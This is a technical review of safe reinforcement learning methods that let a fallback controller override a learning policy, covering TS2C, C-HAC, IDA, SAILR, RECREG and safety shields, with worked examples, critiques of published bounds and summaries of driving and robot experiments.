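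A threshold of 1.2 is small for a single action, equivalent to little more than a metre of lost progress, but the learner may lose that much on every step. Leaving the road reduces this fallback's return by about 80, the 75 it would still have earned plus the penalty of 5. A learner that leaves the road with a probability of 1.5 percent on each step loses 1.2 on average and keeps control. Over 100 steps, or ten seconds of driving, it has a 78 percent chance of leaving the road, and its return is about 27 instead of 75. The loss is 48 rather than 120 (1.2 for each of 100 steps) only because the run ends when the car leaves the road.

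To guarantee 90 percent of this fallback's return, τ would have to be 0.075, or about seven centimetres of progress per action.

### When the value estimates are wrong

So far the rule has used the true Q_f, but in any realistic task the designer has to estimate it. Suppose the estimate is off by at most δ for every state and action. V_f is the average of Q_f over the fallback's actions, so a V_f calculated from the same estimate is also off by at most δ. The rule subtracts one quantity from the other. In the worst case the estimate is δ too low for the fallback and δ too high for the learner, and a true loss of τ + 2δ looks like a loss of τ. Putting this larger loss into the derivation gives

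J(π_c) ≥ J(π_f) − (τ + 2δ)/(1−γ)

In the reference case with τ = 0.1, an error of δ = 0.1 lowers the floor from 90 to 70. An error of 1, which is 1 percent of V_f, lowers it to −110. Even with τ close to zero, a floor of 90 requires δ to be at most 0.05, which is 0.05 percent of V_f.

Real errors may do less damage than this. An error that shifts all the action values in a state by the same amount cancels in the subtraction. An error that underrates the learner's actions relative to the fallback's only causes an unnecessary override, so the learner loses some practice but the combined policy loses nothing relative to the fallback. The floor drops according to how far the estimate errs in the learner's favour, averaged over the states where the learner has control.

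That average may be worse than a test on randomly chosen states would suggest. TS2C penalises the learner for each override, so the learner benefits from finding states where the estimate overvalues its actions. The estimate is also least reliable for actions the fallback doesn't take, which are the actions for which a value-based rule is supposed to be better than a probability-based one.

### A limit on safety cost

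A floor on reward does not limit crashes unless the reward includes them. Xue and colleagues therefore define a combined reward r − ηc, where c is the safety cost of a step (1 for a crash, say) and η is the amount of reward that one unit of cost cancels. If the rule uses values calculated from this combined reward, the floor becomes

J(π_c) − ηC(π_c) ≥ J(π_f) − ηC(π_f) − τ/(1−γ)

where C is the expected discounted total of the safety cost. Rearranging gives an upper limit on the cost:

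C(π_c) ≤ C(π_f) + τ/(η(1−γ)) + [J(π_c) − J(π_f)]/η

(They print the factor 1−w in the middle term here too, and it fails for the same reason. Their appendix also writes the combined reward as r + ηc. With that sign, the argument would give a lower limit on cost.)

The last term allows the combined policy one more crash for every η units of reward it gets beyond the fallback's. Suppose the fallback's cost is 0.1, τ is 0.1 and η is 10. If the combined policy gets the same reward as the fallback, its cost is at most 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. If it gets 20 more, the limit rises to 3.1.

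A designer can shrink the two extra terms to 0.01 and 0.02 by raising η to 1,000, which makes the limit 0.13. But the value estimate must then predict crashes very accurately. An error of 0.01 in the predicted number of crashes becomes an error of 10 in the combined value, which adds 2 crashes to the limit by the formula with δ. The same error in predicted crashes adds 2 crashes to the limit for any η.

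This limit contains the effective horizon only once, but so does the direct count of EGPO's failures. EGPO's limit also doesn't loosen when the learner earns more reward.

### TS2C in practice

TS2C estimates Q_f before the learner starts to drive. For 50,000 steps, the fallback drives with random noise added to its controls, so the car also reaches states the fallback normally avoids. Ten neural networks, identical except for their starting weights, learn to predict Q_f from these data. The rule uses the average of their predictions. The fallback also takes over whenever the variance of the ten predictions for the learner's action exceeds 2.5, because high variance suggests the data do not cover the situation.

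These extra overrides cannot lower the floor, since overridden steps add nothing to the loss, but they don't guarantee accurate values. A variance of 2.5 is a standard deviation of about 1.6, which is larger than τ, and networks trained on the same data can produce similar but wrong values.

The noise is another difference between the theorem and the algorithm. The training formula also adds noise to the fallback's later actions, so the networks learn the value of leaving the car to a *noisy* fallback. If noise never improves on the fallback's own choice, the derivation still works, but with the noisy fallback's return as the baseline. That baseline would be low, because the noise has a variance of 0.5 (a standard deviation of 0.7) on controls that run from −1 to 1.

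The learner trains with soft actor-critic on all steps, including those the fallback controlled. Its training reward drops by 1 on the step before each override, which discourages actions that lead to overrides.

For the main experiment in MetaDrive, Xue and colleagues took strong, medium and weak fallbacks from three stages of one training run. With each fallback, TS2C's learner converged within 200,000 steps to a level of performance that did not depend on the fallback's. It outperformed the medium and weak fallbacks on test scenes, while EGPO and Importance Advising stayed near those fallbacks' level. Importance Advising is an older method that hands control to the fallback in states where the choice of action matters a lot, whatever the learner proposes. TS2C had the lowest cost during training, and its override rate fell quickly once the learner began to drive.

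With the medium fallback, TS2C also earned more reward and had a lower training cost than two standard algorithms that trained without a fallback. It worked with fallbacks trained by different methods, including one that had only imitated recorded driving.

When Xue and colleagues gave TS2C a probability-based rule and changed nothing else, it performed poorly. Using a single value network or removing the penalty for overrides also hurt performance. These results, from four random seeds per method, are good evidence that judging actions by their value helps a learner outperform a mediocre fallback. They are not evidence for the floor, because at τ = 1.2 it is too low for any sensible driver to violate, and because the test scores measure the learner driving alone, which the floor doesn't cover.

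They acknowledge that TS2C, unlike a probability test, needs a reward signal. If nobody can write down a reward for good driving, it has no values to compare.

### Requiring confidence in the learner

Li and colleagues use a similar rule when the fallback is a policy that imitates a human driver. Their method, C-HAC, has two stages. In the first, a person watches the car drive in MetaDrive and takes the wheel when necessary. A policy learns from these corrections by assigning a value of +1 to what the person did and −1 to what the car was about to do. In the second stage, the person is no longer involved. The human-guided policy becomes the fallback, and a copy of it becomes the learner, which trains to earn more reward.

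For each party's proposed action, a network predicts the mean and the standard deviation of the return. From these the rule calculates the probability that the learner's action would lead to the higher return. The fallback acts unless that probability exceeds a required confidence p, which is 0.85 in the experiments. This amounts to letting the learner act only if

Q(learner's action) − Q(fallback's action) > 1.04 × √(σ_l² + σ_f²)

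where σ_l and σ_f are the two standard deviations, and 85 percent of a standard normal distribution lies below 1.04. TS2C tolerates actions that are slightly worse than the fallback's, whereas C-HAC at this setting requires the learner's action to look clearly better. If the network's values were exactly Q_f, the learner would act only where it improved on the fallback, and the lemma would give J(π_c) ≥ J(π_f) with no allowance.

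The theorem that Li and colleagues print is different:

J(π_c) ≥ J(π_f) − (1−w) √2 σ_max z/(1−γ)

Here σ_max is an upper limit on the standard deviations, and z is the point below which a share 1−p of the normal distribution lies. At p = 0.85, z is −1.04, which makes the allowance negative. The inequality then implies a guaranteed improvement over the fallback that grows with σ_max. This cannot be right, because any number above an upper limit is also an upper limit, so one could raise the guaranteed return at will. Guaranteeing an improvement of this form would require a *lower* limit on the standard deviations.

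The formula makes sense when p is below 0.5, so that the learner may act even if its action is probably worse than the fallback's. At p = 0.4 and with standard deviations of at most 1, the formula permits a loss of 0.36 per step. Without the faulty factor 1−w, this comes to a permitted loss of 36 in the reference case.

The theorem uses the fallback's value function, but in the algorithm's second stage the network learns the value of continuing with the *learner*. At first this makes no difference, because the learner starts as a copy of the fallback. As the learner changes, the rule no longer judges actions by the fallback's values, so the floor relative to the fallback no longer holds. But the rule also becomes less short-sighted. In the overtaking example, if the learner continues afterwards, pulling out is worth 149.3 and following for one more step is worth 148.8, so the rule allows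 pulling out even with no tolerance for worse actions.

The predicted standard deviation measures how much returns vary from run to run, not how wrong the network is. In traffic, that variation would stay large no matter how much data the network had. The disagreement between TS2C's networks comes closer to detecting a lack of data.

In the experiments, the first stage took 50,000 steps, of which a human drove 15,000. The resulting policy reached its destination in 83 percent of test runs, with 0.31 crashes per run. After another 950,000 steps in the second stage, the success rate was 91 percent and the crash rate 0.16. Training caused 176 crashes in total. The safest ordinary reinforcement learning method in the comparison crashed more than 7,000 times over the same number of steps and finished with a success rate of 77 percent.

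Li and colleagues also tested what happens when the reward first takes over from human guidance. Without shared control, performance dropped by 70 percent. Comparing only the predicted means, which is the same as p = 0.5, reduced the drop to 50 percent, and raising the required confidence to p = 0.85 reduced it to 20 percent. With exact values for the fallback, the combined policy should not have declined at all, so even a 20 percent drop suggests that errors in the estimates matter.

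### An AI copilot that overrides a human pilot

*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reverses the usual roles. A human pilot is in the learner's position, although nobody is training a policy to replace the AI copilot, which takes over when the pilot's action is worth too little.

The copilot isn't told the pilot's goal, a difficulty TS2C doesn't have. In the computer game Lunar Lander, the pilot has to land a small rocket at one of nine sites, and only the pilot can see which one. An action that is bad for one site may be right for another. The copilot therefore compares its own action with the pilot's for each possible goal, and takes over only if its own is worth more for all of them. It prevents the pilot from tipping the rocket over, which is bad for every site, but allows drifting left, which may be right for some.

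The values come from a third policy, an expert that McMahan and colleagues trained with full knowledge of the goal. They recorded 10 million of the expert's actions, removed the information about goals, and trained the copilot on the remaining data. The copilot is a diffusion model. It adds some noise to the pilot's action and then removes noise step by step, which moves the action towards one the expert might have taken.

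Their theorem states that the combined policy does at least as well as a near-optimal pilot, and at least as well as the copilot if the pilot is very poor. It rests on two inequalities. The one for the pilot is

J(π_c) ≥ J(pilot) − w R D [γ/(1−γ)]²

where R is the range of the reward and D is the average distance between the two policies. At γ = 0.99 the squared factor is 9,801. If the two never agree on an action, D is 2, and with w at 1 percent the allowance is 196R. No two returns can differ by more than 100R. McMahan and colleagues get their clean statement by letting w go to zero, but at w = 0 the copilot never acts and the combined policy simply is the pilot. The lemma gives an allowance of this form for any override rule, so the inequality doesn't show that comparing values helps.

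The inequality for the copilot has 1−w in place of w, and its proof contains an error. The proof assumes that when the copilot does not take over, the pilot's action is at least as good for every goal, but the rule guarantees this only for at least one. A pilot who steers confidently towards the wrong site can do very badly on the actual goal without triggering an override.

A deeper reason for the weak guarantee is that the rule compares actions as if the expert took over afterwards, but the expert never flies. Under this rule, the copilot might choose a fast approach that the expert would land but the human would crash. In TS2C, the values refer to the policy that takes over when things go wrong, which makes a lower bound with a single horizon factor possible.

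The experimental results are much stronger than the theorem. Eight people who had never played the game flew 90 landings each under three conditions, without knowing which condition they were in. Alone, they landed at the right site 14 percent of the time and crashed 86 percent of the time. With a copilot that adjusted every action, they succeeded 68 percent of the time. With IDA, where the copilot intervened only according to the rule, they succeeded 92 percent of the time. They also found IDA the easiest to fly with.

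The copilot that adjusted every action crashed less often than IDA (3.6 percent compared with 8.2 percent), partly because it did not always land. About 14 percent of its attempts ran out of time, and another 14 percent ended at the wrong site.

McMahan and colleagues also tested simulated pilots. An expert pilot succeeded every time both alone and with IDA, but only 93 percent of the time with the constant copilot. For a pilot whose controls were sometimes random, IDA raised the success rate from 21 to 83 percent. The second task was to move a robot arm to a target that could appear anywhere within reach. The constant copilot reached no targets, even with an expert pilot. IDA left the expert's rate unchanged at 18.8 targets per minute and raised the erratic pilot's from 1.6 to 3.3.

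IDA was less effective when the expert's training episodes did not begin from randomised starting states. The expert's value estimates were then poor in unfamiliar states, where a novice pilot spends a lot of time.

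## Overriding actions riskier than the fallback's

TS2C can limit crashes only by trading them against reward. SAILR, the method of Wagener and colleagues, leaves reward out of the test. For each action the learner proposes, it estimates F(s, a), the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the system takes action a now and the fallback acts from then on. F(s) is the average of F(s, a) over the fallback's own actions, which is the risk of handing over immediately. The fallback takes over when

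F(s, a) − F(s) > τ

As before, these probabilities are discounted, so later failures count for less. The rule also applies to each action separately. TS2C lets through the learner that drives into a ditch on one step in a thousand, but this rule would stop it as it steers toward the ditch.

### Why the fallback needs to be safe only at the start

Suppose a car's fallback can only brake. On the dry road where every run starts, handing over to the fallback leads to a crash with probability 0.001. On an icy bend, braking locks the wheels and the crash probability rises to 0.6. The learner proposes to coast through the bend, with a crash probability of 0.1. A rule that capped risk at 0.01 would reject coasting and make the car brake. SAILR's rule compares 0.1 with 0.6 and lets the learner coast.

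If braking were certain to cause a crash on the next step, no action could be riskier, and the rule would permit everything. Wagener and colleagues intend this, since an override can't help where the fallback is useless. (Discounting makes the switch-off gradual. A certain crash ten steps away counts as 0.90 and an immediate one as 0.99, so with a small τ the rule still blocks actions that bring the crash forward.)

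This leaves the learner unprotected on the ice. The guarantee still holds because the rule counts the risk of the ice before the car reaches it. An action on the dry road that leads to the bend with probability 0.01 raises the fallback's risk by about 0.006, so the rule blocks it if τ is smaller than that. With τ = 0, no permitted action raises the fallback's discounted risk, averaged over the possible next states. That risk starts at 0.001 and would be 1 after a crash, so the combined policy's failure probability is at most 0.001.

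### The limit on the failure probability

Nobody knows the true F in a realistic task, so the theorem covers any estimate that is sufficiently consistent with itself. A rule is σ-admissible if, for every action in every safe state, F(s, a) lies between 0 and γ and

F(s, a) + σ ≥ γ × (average of F over the next state)

where F is 1 in a state in which failure has just occurred. In words, the estimated risk of an action may fall short of the discounted risk estimated one step later by at most σ. The fallback's exact risk satisfies this with σ = 0. Applying the inequality over and over shows that the true risk never exceeds the estimate by more than σ/(1−γ).

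Admissibility alone doesn't make a rule useful. When γ = 0.99, an estimate of 0.99 for everything is admissible with σ = 0, but all the differences are then zero, so the rule never overrides anything.

The proof of the safety theorem uses the same cancellation as the performance difference lemma. Let P be the combined policy's failure probability. Then

P − F(start) = average, over runs of π_c, of the sum of γ^t [γF(s_{t+1}) − F(s_t)] over the steps before failure

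Everything in the sum cancels except −F(s_0) and, in runs that fail at some step T, γ^T, which averages to P. By admissibility, each bracket is on average at most σ + F(s_t, a_t) − F(s_t). For a learner's action that the rule permits, this is at most σ + τ. For the fallback's actions, the difference averages to zero, which leaves σ. The weights γ^t add up to at most 1/(1−γ), so

P ≤ F(start) + (σ + τ)/(1−γ)

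The numerator in Theorem 2 of Wagener and colleagues is min(σ + τ, 2γ), because an estimate can be wrong by at most γ and two estimates can differ by at most γ. At γ = 0.99, a numerator of 2γ gives an allowance of 198, so this cap never makes a vacuous bound informative.

The sum stops at failure, which makes a sharper limit possible. The average discounted number of steps before failure is (1−P)/(1−γ), not 1/(1−γ). Using this and solving for P gives

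P ≤ [(1−γ)F(start) + σ + τ] / [(1−γ) + σ + τ]

This formula appears as an intermediate step in the paper's appendix (the line above it has P where 1−P belongs), and it never exceeds 1. For a fallback with an estimated starting risk of 0.1 percent, the two limits at γ = 0.99 are:

| σ + τ | Limit in Theorem 2 | Sharper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.001 | 10.1% | 9.2% |
| 0.01 | 100.1% | 50.1% |
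| 0.08 | 800.1% | 88.9% |
| 0.2 | 2,000.1% | 95.2% |

To guarantee that the learner adds at most one percentage point of risk, σ + τ must therefore be at most 0.0001. The sharper limit cannot be improved without further assumptions. If the fallback never fails and the learner takes an action with a risk of exactly τ at every step, the failure probability is τ/(1−γ+τ), which equals the limit.

The one percentage point applies to discounted risk. Without discounting, an extra chance of 0.0001 per step adds up to 9.5 percent over 1,000 steps.

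### Capping absolute risk with a budget

A cap on absolute risk can also work with a fallback that is safe only when used from the start of a run, if the cap works as a budget. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) gives each step t an allowance ε_t, and the allowances add up to at most ε, the total risk the designer accepts. The learner's action goes through only if the risk of taking it and then using the fallback for the rest of the run is below ε_t. Nothing is discounted, so the limit applies to the whole run.

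The probability of failure is at most the fallback's risk from the start plus the sum of the per-step allowances ε_t. The proof gives only that sum, ε, because it omits failures that happen before the learner has acted. It attributes each failure to the last action the learner took before it. Only the fallback acted after that, so the chance of such a failure is below ε_t, and adding up the steps gives ε. Suppose ε is 0.01, split equally over ten steps, and every possible first action has a 0.009 chance of causing a crash. The fallback takes the first step because 0.009 exceeds the allowance of 0.001. If the learner then takes nine actions with a risk of just under 0.001 each, the total risk is about 0.018.

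With ε = 0.01 and 100 steps, an equal split allows a risk of 0.0001 per step. SAILR's threshold is also 0.0001, but it is added to the fallback's risk, whereas this allowance includes that risk. If the fallback's risk stayed at 0.001, a learner that was no riskier than the fallback could never act. On the icy bend, the budget rule makes the car brake. For runs of unlimited length, the allowances have to shrink, and one series that Goodall and Belardinelli suggest allows less than one in a million for the hundredth step.

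They consider an equal split too cautious, and describe a version that subtracts only each step's immediate chance of failure and carries the rest of the budget forward. As described, this version loses the guarantee when failures take time to develop. At every step, a learner could take an action with a 1 percent chance of making a crash ten steps later unavoidable. These actions have no immediate risk, so the budget wouldn't shrink, but over 100 steps the probability of causing an unavoidable crash would reach 63 percent.

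Measured safety was above target in three of four small test problems with fully known dynamics. In the fourth, it was 95.1 percent against a target of 96 percent, a shortfall within measurement error.

### Building the risk estimate

Suppose a designer can compute a σ-admissible estimate only to within an error of δ. The computed value may be δ too low for the action and δ too high for the next state, and discounting reduces the second error to γδ. The approximate rule is therefore admissible with σ + (1+γ)δ in place of σ. The estimate at the start may also be off by δ, so the approximation adds 2δ/(1−γ) in total to the bound on risk above the fallback's true risk, the same as for errors in TS2C's reward values.

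Even with σ and τ both zero, keeping the added term below one percentage point requires δ to be at most 0.00005. For a single action with a true risk of 0.001, reducing the standard error to that size takes about 400,000 trial runs. With an error of 0.01, Theorem 2 is vacuous and the sharper limit is 67 percent.

Goodall and Belardinelli prove a similarly demanding guarantee for risks computed from a learned model. The learner has to try every action in every state on the order of S(H/ε′)² times, where S is the number of states, H is the number of steps within which a danger becomes apparent, and ε′ is smaller than the risk allowed per step. With H = 10 and ε′ = 0.0001, this is ten billion times the number of states.

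Wagener and colleagues list several ways to construct an admissible rule. The simplest takes one existing policy as the fallback and uses its exact risk, which gives σ = 0. The rule stays admissible if the fallback instead picks the action with the lowest estimated risk.

A designer with several fallbacks can combine them by taking the lowest of their estimates for each action and overriding with the action that minimises this value. The combination is admissible with the largest σ among its members, because in the next state it can always do at least as well, by its own estimates, as any one of them. It may also be safer than all of them. For example, if one controller is good at braking and another at steering round obstacles, the combination can brake now and steer on the next step.

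Planning ahead also reduces σ. With a model of the environment, one can replace the estimate for an action by the lowest risk reachable within k further steps, and use the original estimate only for what happens after that. This multiplies σ by γ^k. At γ = 0.99 the improvement is slow. Planning 16 steps ahead removes only 15 percent of σ, and reducing σ from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes 459 steps. These are worst-case figures, and a short plan may do much better when dangers develop quickly.

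The best rule in principle uses the safest possible policy as the fallback, together with its exact risk. Wagener and colleagues prove that this rule is the least restrictive of all rules with σ = τ = 0 whose estimated starting risk is as low as any policy can achieve. Before its first override, the learner can do anything under this rule that it could do under any of the others. All these rules assign the same risk to the fallback in the states the learner reaches, but the others may overestimate the risk of an action and so block more.

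Even the least restrictive override rule can be very restrictive. Suppose a car has zero risk if it stays parked and a risk of 0.00005 if it pulls out and parks again. With τ = 0, the car never moves. It can drive only if τ is positive.

### Failures during training

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. The learner trained as if every override ended the run with a penalty. They compared SAILR with three constrained-learning methods, which limit the expected cost of failures during training but have no fallback. The first was constrained policy optimization (CPO). The second adjusted a penalty for failures as training went on, and the third did the same but also used a learned filter for unsafe actions.

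The first robot is a point that earns reward for moving quickly round a circle of radius 5, but it must stay within 2.5 units of the centre line. The fallback brakes until the robot stops. One version of SAILR used neural networks to estimate risk, with τ = 0.08. Two others simulated the fallback's braking, with τ = 0, one using an accurate model and the other a model with half the robot's true mass. All three had fewer violations during training and better final performance than the constrained methods.

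The second robot is the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a plane and must keep one part of its body within a range of heights. The paper reports that SAILR had fewer violations by "orders of magnitude", but it plots the counts without tabulating them. The version with no violations ended the run whenever the predicted next height was out of range. This is easy in a simulator, but a physical robot can't be reset in the middle of a fall. The other versions used a fallback that planned 16 steps ahead, with τ = 0.2.

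The theorem is vacuous for thresholds of 0.08 and 0.2. In their experiments, Wagener and colleagues replaced the cost of 1 at failure with one that rises gradually as the robot approaches the limit, so the thresholds do not refer to failure probabilities. This made the rule much stricter in practice than the numbers suggest. For the point robot, the cost is 0 at a distance of 0.5 from the boundary and rises to 1 at the boundary, and a robot that stops inside this margin incurs the cost again at every later step. By their formula, an action that moves the stopping point 0.0004 units further into the margin is enough to reach the threshold of 0.08. For the half-cheetah, one step a fifth of the way into the margin has a cost of 0.2, equal to the threshold.

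If τ = 0, the model is accurate, and the robot can brake from its starting state without entering the margin, then the fallback's gradual cost is zero. The combined policy's cost must then also be zero, so it is guaranteed never to reach the boundary.

The margin also compensates for errors in the model. At its top speed of 2, the robot needs 2 units to stop, but the model with half the mass predicts 1. A margin of 0.5 covers the difference up to a speed of about 1.4. When the experimenters went back to a cost of 1 at failure and 0 before it, the version with the half-mass model had many violations and its learning became unstable. Only the version with the accurate model was both safe during training and successful afterwards.

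Theorem 2 holds for any learner, however risky its actions. On the half-cheetah, though, reducing the learner's penalty for overrides led to more violations during training, which suggests that part of the safety came from the learner's caution, not just the rule.

The counts also exclude the trials used to build the risk estimate. The neural networks for the point robot learned from 10 million trials, spread evenly over all states and actions, while training itself took 2 million steps. Some of the trials must have started close to the boundary at full speed, where the robot cannot stop in time.

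A more recent experiment gives a less one-sided comparison with constrained learning. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) describes SAILR as the closest earlier work but does not run it. Its own fallback takes over whenever a robot leaves a region around its normal upright posture. On the paper's version of the half-cheetah, the robot fell 15 times on average during training, compared with 17 for CPO, 9 for another constrained method and 3,899 for an unconstrained learner. On a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, the fallback method led to far fewer falls than the constrained methods, 830 compared with 37,364 and 12,859.

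Daneshmand and colleagues also count the falls from training the fallback. If all of these are added to one training run's total, the reduction in falls relative to the ordinary learner shrinks from 255-fold to 21-fold on the half-cheetah, and from 21-fold to 2.8-fold on the Go1.

Their tests with unreliable fallbacks show that handing over control without checking whether the fallback will help can cause more falls. On a four-legged robot called Ant, the fallback succeeded in only 70 to 91 percent of attempts. The robot fell about 52,000 and 55,000 times under two older methods that relied on this fallback, compared with 37,600 times under an ordinary learner without a fallback. It fell 866 times under their own method, because the learner also imitated the fallback's successful recoveries and so learned to manage without it. On a simulated walker, fallbacks that were poor enough tripled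 the number of falls. SAILR's comparison of risks should prevent some of these harmful takeovers, but only if its estimate of F(s) reflects how often the fallback fails.

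## Overriding before recovery becomes impossible

A fallback that takes over too late cannot prevent a crash, however well it drives. Shields and safety filters, which are nearly the same thing, therefore allow the learner's action only if the fallback could still bring the system to safety from the state that follows. Otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately. SAILR's rule compares two risks, but the basic form of this rule only checks whether recovery would still be possible.

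Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 42.5 m away, and the fallback brakes at 5 m/s². The car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop, so it is still safe. The learner wants to accelerate at 3 m/s² for 0.1 seconds, until the next decision. In that time the car covers 2 m and reaches 20.3 m/s, and from there it needs another 41.2 m to stop. The total is about 43.2 m, so the rule blocks the action. Coasting for 0.1 seconds needs only 42 m in total, so the rule permits it. A rule that looked only at the current state would have let the car accelerate, and by the next check it would have been too late to brake. (These figures assume that the brakes respond at once, which a human driver's foot does not.)

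### Safety by induction

The proof uses two sets of states. The invariant set contains only safe states, and the system never leaves it while the fallback is in control. For the car, these are the states where it has stopped short of the obstacle. The larger recoverable set contains every state from which the fallback reaches the invariant set within N steps without passing through an unsafe state.

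Suppose the car starts in a recoverable state. The rule permits the learner's action only if the next state is recoverable. If the rule blocks the action, the fallback acts instead and moves the car one step along a path that the fallback can complete safely, so the next state is also recoverable. By induction, every state the car visits is recoverable and therefore safe.

This guarantee holds for any learner, even one that tries to crash, and its proof has no allowance for error that grows with the length of the run. However, it requires exact predictions of where the learner's action leads and what the fallback will do afterwards.

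Goodall and Belardinelli trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Seto, Krogh and colleagues described in 1998 as a safe way to upgrade a control system while it is running. A trusted controller stands by and takes over if the new one endangers the system. In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields for reinforcement learning, but only for finite sets of states and actions. For continuous systems, one can compute the largest possible recoverable set in advance, but *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit of the standard method at six state dimensions.

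At each step, Bastani's model predictive shielding (2021) simulates the learner's action followed by N steps of the fallback and checks only that path, instead of computing the set. This scales to much larger systems, but the check is only as accurate as the simulation. Suppose the road is wet and the car brakes at 4 m/s² instead of the predicted 5. With the obstacle 43.3 m away, the rule permits the learner to accelerate, and the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s even though the fallback brakes as hard as it can. The induction fails because the car cannot follow the safe path that the simulation found.

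A designer who knows only that the car can brake at no less than 4 m/s² can use 4 m/s² in the check, and the proof holds again. But the learner may then accelerate only when the obstacle is at least 53.5 m away, even on a dry road.

### When recovery is only probable

When wind or sensor noise makes it impossible to guarantee recovery, the rule can let the learner act at step t if the fallback would recover with probability at least 1 − ε_t. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) shows that the probability of failure over a whole run is at most the sum of ε_t over all steps.

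The argument resembles the one for RECREG's budget rule, but here the fallback adds no starting risk, because every run starts in the invariant set, where the fallback never fails. With ε_t = 0.0001, the limit is 2 percent for a run of 200 steps and 10 percent for a run of 1,000.

Unlike model predictive shielding, this method starts without a model of the system's dynamics and learns one with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the next state together with a margin of uncertainty, which is narrow near past data and wide elsewhere. Because the fallback is a simple linear controller, a formula gives the growth of this uncertainty along its path. The learner may act if the region of likely states stays within the safe set for N steps and ends up inside the invariant set. The alternative is to simulate many random recoveries. To be 99 percent confident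 that the risk is below 0.0001, one needs about 46,000 of them without a single failure, at every check. (The paper gives the per-step risk in its experiments as 0.00001, but both this figure and its printed guarantees fit 0.0001.)

The proof assumes that the model's errors stay within a known multiple of its stated uncertainty, which happens with probability 1−δ. If they don't, every check in a run may be wrong at once, so the limit on total risk is the sum of the ε_t plus δ. The proof also treats the uncertainty as normally distributed at every step, although nonlinear dynamics distort the distribution. Finally, someone must supply the fallback and its invariant set in advance, which requires some knowledge of the system that the method otherwise doesn't need.

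Even with a perfect model, the printed test does not account for the number of steps in a recovery. It sizes each region so that the state has a probability of at most ε_t of crossing any given boundary at that step. A recovery takes N steps, so the argument limits the risk of one check only to Nε_t. Goodall and Belardinelli use N = 100 and ε_t = 0.0001 for a simulated hopping robot, which gives a limit of 1 percent per check. Over 1,000 steps, these limits add up to 10, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. Dividing ε_t by 100 would correct for the number of recovery steps and widen each region by only 28 percent.

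In the experiments, the method had no failures at the end of training in any of ten tasks, but it had some early on, while the model was still poor. In one obstacle course it earned a reward of 22.9, compared with −1.8 for model predictive shielding, which was given the exact dynamics. A method that only penalised violations earned 34.2 there but broke the safety limit in every run. On the hopping robot, the fallback took over at every step. The robot collected the full reward for staying upright but never hopped, because the invariant set around its resting position was too small to allow anything else.

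### Training a better fallback

The learner can safely take more actions when the fallback can recover from more situations. At 20 m/s, a car whose fallback can only brake has to stay at least 40 m from an obstacle, whereas one whose fallback can also steer may be safe at 30 m.

RECREG trains its fallback alongside the learner. The fallback minimises its probability of ever failing, with late failures counting as much as early ones. As the fallback improves, the rule can permit more of the learner's actions. The rule can also enforce conditions that depend on earlier events in a run, because RECREG adds a small record of those events to the state. In the submarine game Seaquest, for example, the learner had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, which required a record with 31 possible values.

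The guarantee requires a fallback that is already good enough in the starting states. It also assumes the fallback that takes over is the same one the rule checked. RECREG's printed algorithm updates the fallback after every step, so the fallback may no longer follow the path that was safe when the rule checked it. Freezing the fallback during each run would prevent this mismatch.

If RECREG has to estimate the dynamics, the errors add up along the recovery path. When the estimated next-state probabilities are off by at most d in total, a risk calculated over H steps is off by at most Hd. With H = 10 and an error of 0.001 per step, the calculated risk may be 0.01 too low, which is a hundred times a per-step allowance of 0.0001. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore require d to be no larger than the allowance divided by H, which is 0.00001 here.

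When the dynamics are known, one can compare RECREG with ProbShield, an earlier method that divides the remaining risk among the possible next states. ProbShield can in theory reach the best return for a given total risk, while RECREG's fixed risk allowance for each step may rule out some good policies. But ProbShield's learner must choose how to divide the risk as well as which action to take, which makes learning harder. RECREG achieved higher returns in all four test problems, for instance 26.3 compared with 19.0 in a grid world with coloured bombs.

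In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) train the fallback before the learner. Their rule uses a backup barrier function, which measures the safety margin the fallback would have if it took over. For the braking car, this margin is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. The rule limits how fast the margin may shrink, and the limit is proportional to the margin left.

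Suppose the room may shrink at a rate of at most 100 percent per second. At 20 m/s, the car may then accelerate at 3 m/s² only if the obstacle is at least 72 m away. At 60 m it may hold its speed but not accelerate, at 50 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s², and at 40 m it must brake fully. The car carries out the permitted action closest to the learner's, so it usually adjusts the learner's action without the fallback taking control.

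The fallback has two parts. Near a resting state, a simple controller keeps the system inside a small invariant set that Yun and colleagues can verify mathematically. Everywhere else, a neural network steers the system towards that set, and its training reward is higher the sooner the system arrives. The network needs no verification, because at every step the rule simulates the path the system would take under the network's control.

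In one test, a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) had to follow a vertical loop that rises to 3.5 m while staying below a 3 m ceiling. With the trained fallback, 84 percent of the relevant states were recoverable, versus 60 percent with a hand-designed one. The learner's typical distance from the loop fell from 1.34 m to 0.59 m. No violations occurred in 10,000 test runs, or in 10,000 runs of a second task in which a vehicle had to stay in its lane.

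With model predictive shielding, the vehicle left the lane in 2.2 percent of runs on that second task, although this method also has a safety proof. In these tests, the controller could change its action only at fixed intervals, and a safety proof does not automatically cover what happens between them. Yun and colleagues' guarantee covers these gaps if the dynamics are smooth and the intervals are short enough. It also requires exact, deterministic dynamics, so a gust of wind missing from the model would undermine it, just as a wet road undermines the braking check.

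### Shields for average cost

Blocking individual actions can be too strict if the designer only wants to limit the average cost. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example with two actions. One has a reward and a cost of 1, the other has neither, and the expected cost must not exceed 0.5. The best policy takes each action half of the time, for an expected reward of 0.5. An ordinary shield would block the first action, which reduces the reward to 0.

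The ProSh shield keeps a running budget for expected cost. The learner assigns part of the budget to each action it might take. If the average of these amounts is over budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated future cost, with just enough probability to bring the average within budget. In the example, if the learner always chose the first action, the shield would allow it half of the time.

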